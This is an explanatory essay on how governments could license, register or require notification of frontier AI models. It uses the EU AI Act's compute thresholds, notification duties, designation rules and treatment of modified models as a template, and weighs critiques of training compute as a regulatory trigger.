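# Licensing and registering frontier AI models: the EU AI Act as a template

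## What a licence, a register and a notification duty each demand

Licensing and registration are two ways for a government to control who may do an activity or sell a product. Governments license banks, airlines and power stations, and they register companies, cars and land. Since 2023 lawmakers and researchers have argued about whether to license or register frontier AI models, the most capable of the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a very large mathematical function with billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Its developer trains it by adjusting these numbers using an enormous amount of text, and often images and sound. The finished model can then write software, translate a contract or answer questions about chemistry.

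The European Union has the fullest rules in force for such models. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many systems. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers. A provider doesn't need a licence to release a model, but must document its models and notify the Commission of any that are large enough.

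The official name of a legal requirement is a poor guide to what it does. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, give the example of American pesticides. Manufacturers "register" them with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs the costs and benefits of each product before approving it, so the registration is really a licence. A requirement should be classified by what officials can do with the information they receive.

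### Four instruments, from the lightest to the strictest

Published disclosure requires the least administration. The developer publishes specified information, usually when it releases the model, and no official has to approve anything. The information may concern the company's own procedures, a particular system (its training data, its scores on public tests, the ways in which people might misuse it), or even a single output, as when a developer has to mark an image as machine-made. The authority decides what developers must publish and in what form. It can fine a company that publishes nothing or publishes falsehoods, if it has the staff to find out, but it does not decide whether the model goes on sale. Guha and colleagues note, however, that a disclosure rule so expensive that only a few companies can comply works in practice like a licence or a ban.

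A notification duty requires a developer to tell the authority that its model meets, or will meet, a criterion in the law. EU providers have two weeks from the day the model meets the criterion or the day it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider sends evidence on that one point, including its estimate of the computation used in training and the method behind the estimate, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The Commission cannot refuse the notification, because the provider has not asked for anything, but the model normally falls into the class that carries extra duties. If a provider does not notify it, the Commission can put the model in that class on its own initiative.

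The United States had a notification duty for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they were training a model above a set size, as Hadfield recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). They also had to report the results of certain safety tests, such as those on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop, though the order did not specify which tests to run. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

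Under a registration scheme, a developer or its model must be on an official list before the developer can lawfully do business. The developer files a form, often pays a fee, and must keep the entry up to date. An official can send back an incomplete form but cannot reject a complete one because the product looks dangerous. Guha and colleagues compare the process to ticking a box. According to *AI Model Registries* (2024), a registry gives a government a view of what the leading models can do, a way to identify the models that a rule covers, and a base on which to build later rules.

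In July 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register that would have covered models just beyond GPT-4, then the largest available. To deploy one, a developer would state the model's number of parameters, the computation used to train it, the amount and sources of its training data, the tests the company ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, and the government would keep the file confidential.

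Under this proposal, business customers would have to check that a model's registration is valid before buying access to it, much as employers in many countries must check that a new worker may legally work there. Officials could then stop sales quickly by suspending a registration, which Hadfield describes as an off-switch. This makes the register partly a licence, because although entry is still automatic, staying on the list depends on an official judgement about danger.

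Under a full licensing regime, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. The authority examines the developer's application and can refuse it, or grant a licence and later withdraw it. An application requires much more than a registration form because it must include evidence that the model or the company meets a standard, which someone must first write. Some laws define the standard in detail, such as the courses and examinations required for a professional licence. Others let officials decide case by case, which is common for export licences. A licence can cover a company, as a banking licence does, or a single product or activity.

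Several of these instruments can apply to one industry at once. Every manufacturer of medical devices for the American market must register and list its devices with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The lowest-risk devices need little more than that, while some of the riskier ones need approval before sale.

### Who has to prove what

In law, the burden of proof is the duty to establish a point, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is insufficient. In a rule about AI models, this burden determines what happens when nobody can show whether a model is safe.

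Under disclosure, the model goes on sale, and a critic or official who thinks the published account is false has to find the evidence. Registration requires a little more of the developer, who must prove that the form is complete and accurate but doesn't have to prove anything about the product's merits. A company register works this way. The founders supply a name and an address for serving legal papers, and the registrar does not judge whether the business is a good idea.

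Under a notification duty, the provider has to make the case about how its model is classified, while the authority has to make the case that the provider has broken any of its duties. An EU provider must supply information showing that its model meets the criterion. If it believes the model should nevertheless not be classed with those that carry extra duties, it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

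A licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant from the start, and the product stays off the market until doubts are resolved. To sell a vaccine in the United States, a manufacturer must submit its laboratory and clinical studies to the FDA and wait while the agency reviews them and, in some cases, inspects the factory. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) contrast licensing, which is preventive, with fines, which a supervisor imposes after a company has broken a rule.

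Who bears the burden of proof matters more for AI than for many products because the developers hold most of the evidence. Anyone can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it, but outsiders cannot rebuild a frontier model, and Hadfield points out that trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements hide much of how companies train them. An authority that bears the burden of proof therefore has to get the information first, which is one reason proposals for strict rules nearly always include a reporting duty.

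### Four points in a model's life

A rule can apply before training, before the company uses the model internally, before release, or after release, and the timing determines what there is to inspect.

Before training, a company has only a plan, a budget and a reservation of computer chips, but an authority can already ask how large the model will be and how the company will protect it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop a model could depend on security against theft, a risk assessment before the training run and an internal register of safety incidents. Regulation at this stage has precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people must register with the federal government and accept inspections even to possess certain dangerous pathogens.

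The second point comes when training has produced a working model that has no customers. Staff and hired testers are already using it, and someone could steal or leak it. A company might never release the model and sell only what the model helps it invent. A rule that begins at release does not cover any of this. That gap is the main argument Anderljung and colleagues give for requiring a development licence as well as a deployment licence.

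Most product law begins at release, and the EU's duties depend largely on it. The legal term is "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models used for research, development or prototyping before then fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. At release, officials can examine a finished product. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, this is also the last chance to stop it, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

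After release, a rule can require the developer to report accidents, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Developers update their models often, and an update can change what a model does or how easily someone can misuse it, so a licensing law has to specify how big a change requires a new application. The FDA has been trying out a compromise for medical software, in which the original approval covers some later changes that the manufacturer described in advance.

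### What brings a model under the rule

Few people want to license or register every model. Guha and colleagues report that Hugging Face, an online repository, held over 120,000 models when they wrote. A law therefore needs a trigger, a property that separates the models it covers from the rest.

The EU and several American laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, as the trigger. Developers can forecast it. A law can instead use capability as measured in tests; one American proposal would have covered models that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the college admissions test. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the better basis for deciding on safety measures. However, nobody can test a model's capability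 before the model exists. They also discuss thresholds for risk itself, like the one in American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions that way.

Two other triggers, company size and type of service, do not depend on the model's internals. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required "dominant" platforms, defined by monthly users and annual sales, to get a licence. A rule based on type of service covers a model because somebody uses it in policing, for example, or offers it to the public as a chatbot. Laws can also combine triggers. The European Commission may add a model to its stricter class on grounds such as test results, number of users or access to tools, even if the model's compute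 alone would not put it there.

Because compute recurs in so many laws, it is worth seeing how to calculate it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

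The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Processing the token takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. In designs that use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active ones count.

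Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold common in American law. The same model would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training, and would need about 42 trillion to reach the American one. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and the AI Act's preamble relies on that fact. Large training runs involve allocating compute in advance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so a duty to notify can arise before the model is trained.

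An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers gives two ways to estimate compute, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the training run takes about 65 days.

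## Which models the EU covers and when providers must notify

The AI Act classifies models first by whether they are general-purpose and then, if they are, by whether they have systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of those with systemic risk must also test them, manage their risks and secure them. Providers mostly classify their own models, by estimating the compute used to train them.

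### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold, so it can be unclear whether, for example, translating forty languages counts as "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test that is easier to check. The model's training compute must exceed 10²³ FLOP, and it must be able to generate language (as text or speech) or to generate images or video from text.

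The 10²³ FLOP threshold comes from recital 98 of the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general enough to count as general-purpose. By the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission proposed a lower threshold in its consultation draft, but raised it after deciding that several of the small models it had based that figure on were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had built them purely for research.

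A model can meet both parts of the test and still not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text and has ten times the required compute, but the European Commission does not treat it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for a model that only composes songs, even though the sung lyrics technically count as speech. A chess or weather model fails the second part of the test regardless of its training compute. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP counts if it can do a wide range of tasks.

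### When a general-purpose model has systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition alone is not enough to classify a particular model, so Article 51 sets out more concretely two ways a model can qualify as having systemic risk.

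The main way for a model to qualify is to have "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this bar to rise as models improve and does not tie it to any fixed level of ability. For now, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026.

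The word "cumulative" pulls in more than the main training run. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning (further training on new data) and the production of synthetic training data that is not public. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out several things:

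- safety tests and other evaluations of the model
- experiments that taught the staff something but whose results they threw away
- the training of separate models that score outputs during training
- the training of a larger model that the new one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation

(For the lower 10²³ test the count is narrower, and takes in only compute that directly changes the model's parameters.)

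Providers must also keep counting compute after pre-training, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold, and then uses another 2.5 × 10²⁴ to teach it to reason through problems. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

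The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act by adopting a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers from the European Parliament and the member states' Council, either of which can block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold, and to add benchmarks alongside it, when technical progress makes this necessary, for instance when better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The Commission has so far kept the threshold at 10²⁵. Its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on such questions in October 2025, including compute thresholds and the use of safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But by February 2026 the Commission had moved the rules on criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities for the year, according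 to an internal document reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Notification, often before training starts

For a large model, the two-week deadline nearly always runs from the day the provider learns that the model will cross the threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes 65 days to train and passes 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 18. If its developer counted the two weeks from that day, it would notify late, because it already knew the total when it reserved the chips. The European Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run begins and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify within two weeks. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must monitor the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

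The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures (here, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Providers can use any estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For the worked model, that means a true value between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold throughout. The margin matters more near the threshold, since a model estimated at 8.5 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.1 × 10²⁵. Providers file through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

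The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025. Companies that were training or planning a large model for the EU market on that day had until 16 August to notify. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so some well-known older models may not have gone through the procedure.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider must argue for an exception in the notification itself. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission asks for benchmark results to support this, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a company whose model is at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with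 middling benchmark results has a better case than the developer of the worked model.

The Commission's view is that a model with systemic risk still has that risk if it refuses dangerous requests, and that such safeguards are part of how the provider must manage it. This reading of the Act seems right to me, because otherwise a company could use the measures required for the stricter class to argue that its model falls outside that class.

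Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider gets a hearing. The Commission sends it a draft decision, gives it access to the file and must state its reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties of the stricter class apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it informs the provider. The acceptance depends on the facts behind it, so the provider must notify again if they change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

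### Designation, alerts and the missing list

The European Commission can also place a model in the class by designation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. The criteria, reproduced on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIII* page, cover the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the number of business and individual users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. The Commission thinks that autonomy or the use of tools could be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software.

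The extra duties start at different times depending on why a model was designated. If it is designated under the Annex XIII criteria, they apply once the provider learns of the decision. If the provider failed to notify the European Commission that its model met the condition, they apply from the day the model met it, and the Commission can fine the provider.

Designation may follow a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, as the Future of Life Institute explains, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, test the model or require changes. Such alerts can have played little part in the first year of the rules, because the panel had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission published *Commission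 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* on 31 July 2026.

A provider whose model the Commission designates under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment, but only after six months and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers no equivalent process to a provider whose model met the compute threshold and whose arguments against classification the Commission rejected.

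Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it sets no deadline for publishing the list. As of early October 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither the list nor a count of how many models providers have notified. Until the list is published, outsiders can estimate which models have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but they cannot tell whether a particular provider has notified the Commission, won an exception or done nothing.

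### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The European Commission treats it as one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the worked model, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

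The Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third, but expects more to do so later.

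Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines set substitute thresholds for modifiers who neither know the original model's compute nor can estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. This can be much lower than the threshold based on the model's actual compute. A company that modifies the model in the worked example without knowing its compute becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a quarter of the amount that would apply if it knew.

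A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is also classified as having it, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties for that class.

The one-third rule leaves at least one case in which a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk but apparently no company has to notify. Suppose a developer releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute. On the indicative figures, the second company is not a provider, and the first did not do the work that took the model over the threshold.

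### Placing on the market and internal use

These rules apply only to models that reach the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or what it charges. A company in California places a model on the market when it first offers EU customers access through an API, posts the parameters on a public download site, or builds the model into a chatbot or phone app that people in the EU can use.

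The rules may also cover a developer outside the EU if a customer builds its model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The European Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU, in which case the customer becomes the provider. The Future of Life Institute finds convincing the broader principle that a model can reach the EU market inside someone else's product, but notes that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

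Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to decide on loans has therefore placed the model on the market, even if nobody outside the bank uses it. Using a model to summarise staff meetings does not count as placing it on the market. The rule is less clear for an AI developer whose engineers use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The answer may depend on how closely that work is tied to the services the developer already sells.

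Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. Read alone, this would remove the exemption for internal use from the models that matter most. But the Act's binding definition leaves out models still in development, and a recital can guide the interpretation of a law's articles but cannot add duties to them. The guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

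The same uncertainty affects early notification. The European Commission describes the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that plans a release must therefore notify before training, but one that plans to keep an equally large model in-house may not have to notify until its plans change.

### How far this is a register

A provider that has notified the Commission of its model can put it on the market without waiting for a reply, because Articles 51 and 52 require neither approval nor a waiting period. Under these articles, the Commission decides only which class a model belongs to. If it rejects a provider's arguments about classification, the provider can still put the model on the market but must meet the extra duties.

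The arrangement is also less than a full registration scheme. The Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to enter them in an EU database, but a general-purpose model needs no entry before release. Its provider must notify the Commission if the model is large enough, and can be fined for failing to. The Commission is supposed to publish a list showing how it has classified the models, but a model does not have to be on that list to be sold.

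## Whether training compute is a sound trigger

The AI Act assigns its stricter duties mainly by training compute, which works only if compute is a good indicator of which models need them. Critics argue that it was never a very good indicator, and that newer ways of training and using models are making it worse.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most detailed case for using training compute. They start from scaling laws, the pattern in past training runs that models trained with the same methods but more compute predict unseen text more accurately. Models that predict text more accurately tend to be better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails when many people depend on it. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly, and the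 danger from any ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Supporters of a training compute trigger defend it, despite its flaws, for its practical advantages. A developer can easily calculate compute before training starts. A cloud company renting out the chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less able, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

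Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million to rent, and those for 10²⁶ about $70 million. These estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments, and assume a rental price they consider optimistic. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies with smaller budgets.

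Heim and Koessler add the condition that a crude trigger should bring only inexpensive or reversible duties. Compute should determine which developers have to notify the authority and examine their models more closely, and the results of that examination should determine which safeguards the models need. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU obliges an online platform to assess its systemic risks but doesn't determine what the assessment will find.

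The AI Act fits Heim and Koessler's approach fairly well. Providers of models above the compute threshold must notify the Commission and evaluate their models, and they can argue that a model is an exception. The Act also requires them to reduce risks and secure the model, which Heim and Koessler would not normally require based on compute alone. Their approach can accommodate these requirements if the Code of Practice makes the required safeguards depend on the evaluation results.

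*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. If a law only requires registration, a company covered by mistake does some unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns much more about the leading models. A law that stops companies from releasing models needs a more careful analysis of costs and benefits. This is a good answer to complaints about harmless models above the threshold, but most objections concern dangerous models below it, which the argument does not address and the authority may never hear about.

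### How well compute tracks risk

The best-known critic is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private data memorised in training, grow with model size, but they appear in models far below either threshold.

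Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as on model size. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and about 7 × 10²³ for Llama-3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. The smaller model does better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point, but this gap is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in size.

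Both models are also well below 10²⁵ FLOP. A first filter still works if it misranks weaker models, as long as the most capable ones are above the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, makes this argument in reply to critics. It concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but notes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

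It has become harder to check whether that is still true because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models, estimates many of the missing figures from benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in models whose compute is known. Using those estimates to show that compute predicts scores would therefore be circular. They are also imprecise, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When Epoch tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold, although the actual figure is below it.

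OpenAI's GPT-5 is probably an exception to the pattern. Epoch's researchers concluded in 2025 that it had likely used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. They think OpenAI had more to gain by putting extra reinforcement learning into a smaller model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training adjusts its parameters to favour the approaches that succeeded. Epoch's mid-2025 list gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5. If that is right, OpenAI's new flagship was below the 10²⁶ threshold common in American law, but the estimate is rough enough that both models could have been above it.

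The case also bears on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large first run, because later training usually added only about 1% more compute and scaling laws describe pre-training. The EU counts both pre-training and later training. Its method looks better now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning, since counting pre-training alone would miss a growing share of the training that makes a model capable. But the EU's total still treats every operation as equal, even though a given amount of later training can improve a model far more than the same amount of extra pre-training.

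Compute thresholds work worst for specialised models. Tools that predict protein structure, for example, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold makes sense for the narrower biological tools, because researchers have not established scaling laws for them and many laboratories could afford to exceed the threshold. Most of these tools would also be too narrow to count as general-purpose in the EU.

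### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, what took 10²⁵ FLOP needs much less three years later:

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

After a little over four years, it needs only 10²³ floating-point operations, the threshold at which the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose.

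Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that it halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, it would fall about 150-fold if it halved every 5 months, but only about 6-fold if it halved every 14.

| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | What took 10²⁵ FLOP needs after three years |
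|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on small models with a survey of other research. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period. Much of the difference came from improvements that help only large models. If so, developers far below the threshold are catching up more slowly than is usually estimated.

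Heim and Koessler describe reasons to lower the threshold over time and reasons to raise it. Lowering it as fast as efficiency improves would keep it at the same level of capability. But that capability may become less dangerous if defenders use the same models or institutions adapt. A lower threshold also covers more companies, including small ones, and the authority has to supervise them all.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. It has to fall as dangerous abilities take less compute to train if the law is meant to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and rise if the law is meant to watch the most advanced models. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has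 grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. But the Act also defines systemic risk by harm to health, safety and society, and a model can still cause such harm long after more advanced models appear.

The Act tells the Commission to consider hardware efficiency as well as better algorithms when it revises the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips do not make a 10²⁵ FLOP model more dangerous, though they let more companies train one.

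A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in a risk index, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* proposed a dynamic threshold to policymakers. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest model. With Grok 4 as the largest, that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would include GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵. Such a rule keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it makes the threshold harder to predict, because a company planning a training run would not know what its competitors were about to release. Older models would also drop out of supervision whether or not they had become safer.

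### How many models are above the threshold

According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 only one developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁵ FLOP that was available in the EU, although outsiders estimated that several others were also above it. By mid-2025, Epoch's list had 33 models above the threshold worldwide, plus 22 that Epoch thought were probably below it but could not rule out. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch labels speculative, were above 10²⁶. The list counts a model and its fine-tuned versions once, and it is more than a year old, so the current number is certainly higher.

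*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶. If so, raising the EU threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 forecast ranges from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms and is spread across more companies.

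These forecasts weaken the argument that a compute threshold covers only a handful of rich companies. Filing a notification takes little work, but the AI Office would have to supervise each of these models, including its evaluations, safeguards and incidents, for as long as it stayed on the market.

### Loopholes and repairs

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) accept compute as a trigger but describe four ways to get a more capable model without crossing the threshold. They wrote about the AI Act and Biden's executive order, which was then in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists three of the four among the main threats to compute-based rules.

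A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, release it, and then train it further through fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos want the law to count this extra training only when it is large enough to create new abilities, because developers fine-tune models constantly and usually with little compute. They propose a cut-off of 15% of the original training compute. Under one well-known scaling law, about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from chance.

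The EU already counts fine-tuning by the original provider, so the proposal is more useful for the gap described in the previous section, where a second company adds 22% to a model's training compute and pushes the total past 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider. A 15% cut-off would count that addition, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest extending the EU's notification duty to fine-tuning on this scale.

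**Distillation and other reuse.** Distillation lets a small "student" model come close to the ability of a larger "teacher" with much less compute. The most troubling case is a company that trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it in-house and sells only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut compute by up to about tenfold. But some of their examples compare the sizes of the two models, which is little guide to the compute needed to reach equal ability. In a direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

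They propose that the law either cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower (10²⁴ FLOP in the EU) to reused models. The first option is more precise, but a company that trains on a competitor's outputs may not know how much compute the competitor used. The European Commission adopted neither option in its guidelines, issued later in 2025, which leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total.

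*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, argues that providers may still fail to avoid the Act through distillation, because a model can also count as having high-impact capabilities based on benchmarks and other technical tools. That is true, but somebody has to run those tests. A provider whose model meets the compute threshold has to come forward, while a model below it may get no attention until officials or the Scientific Panel notice it.

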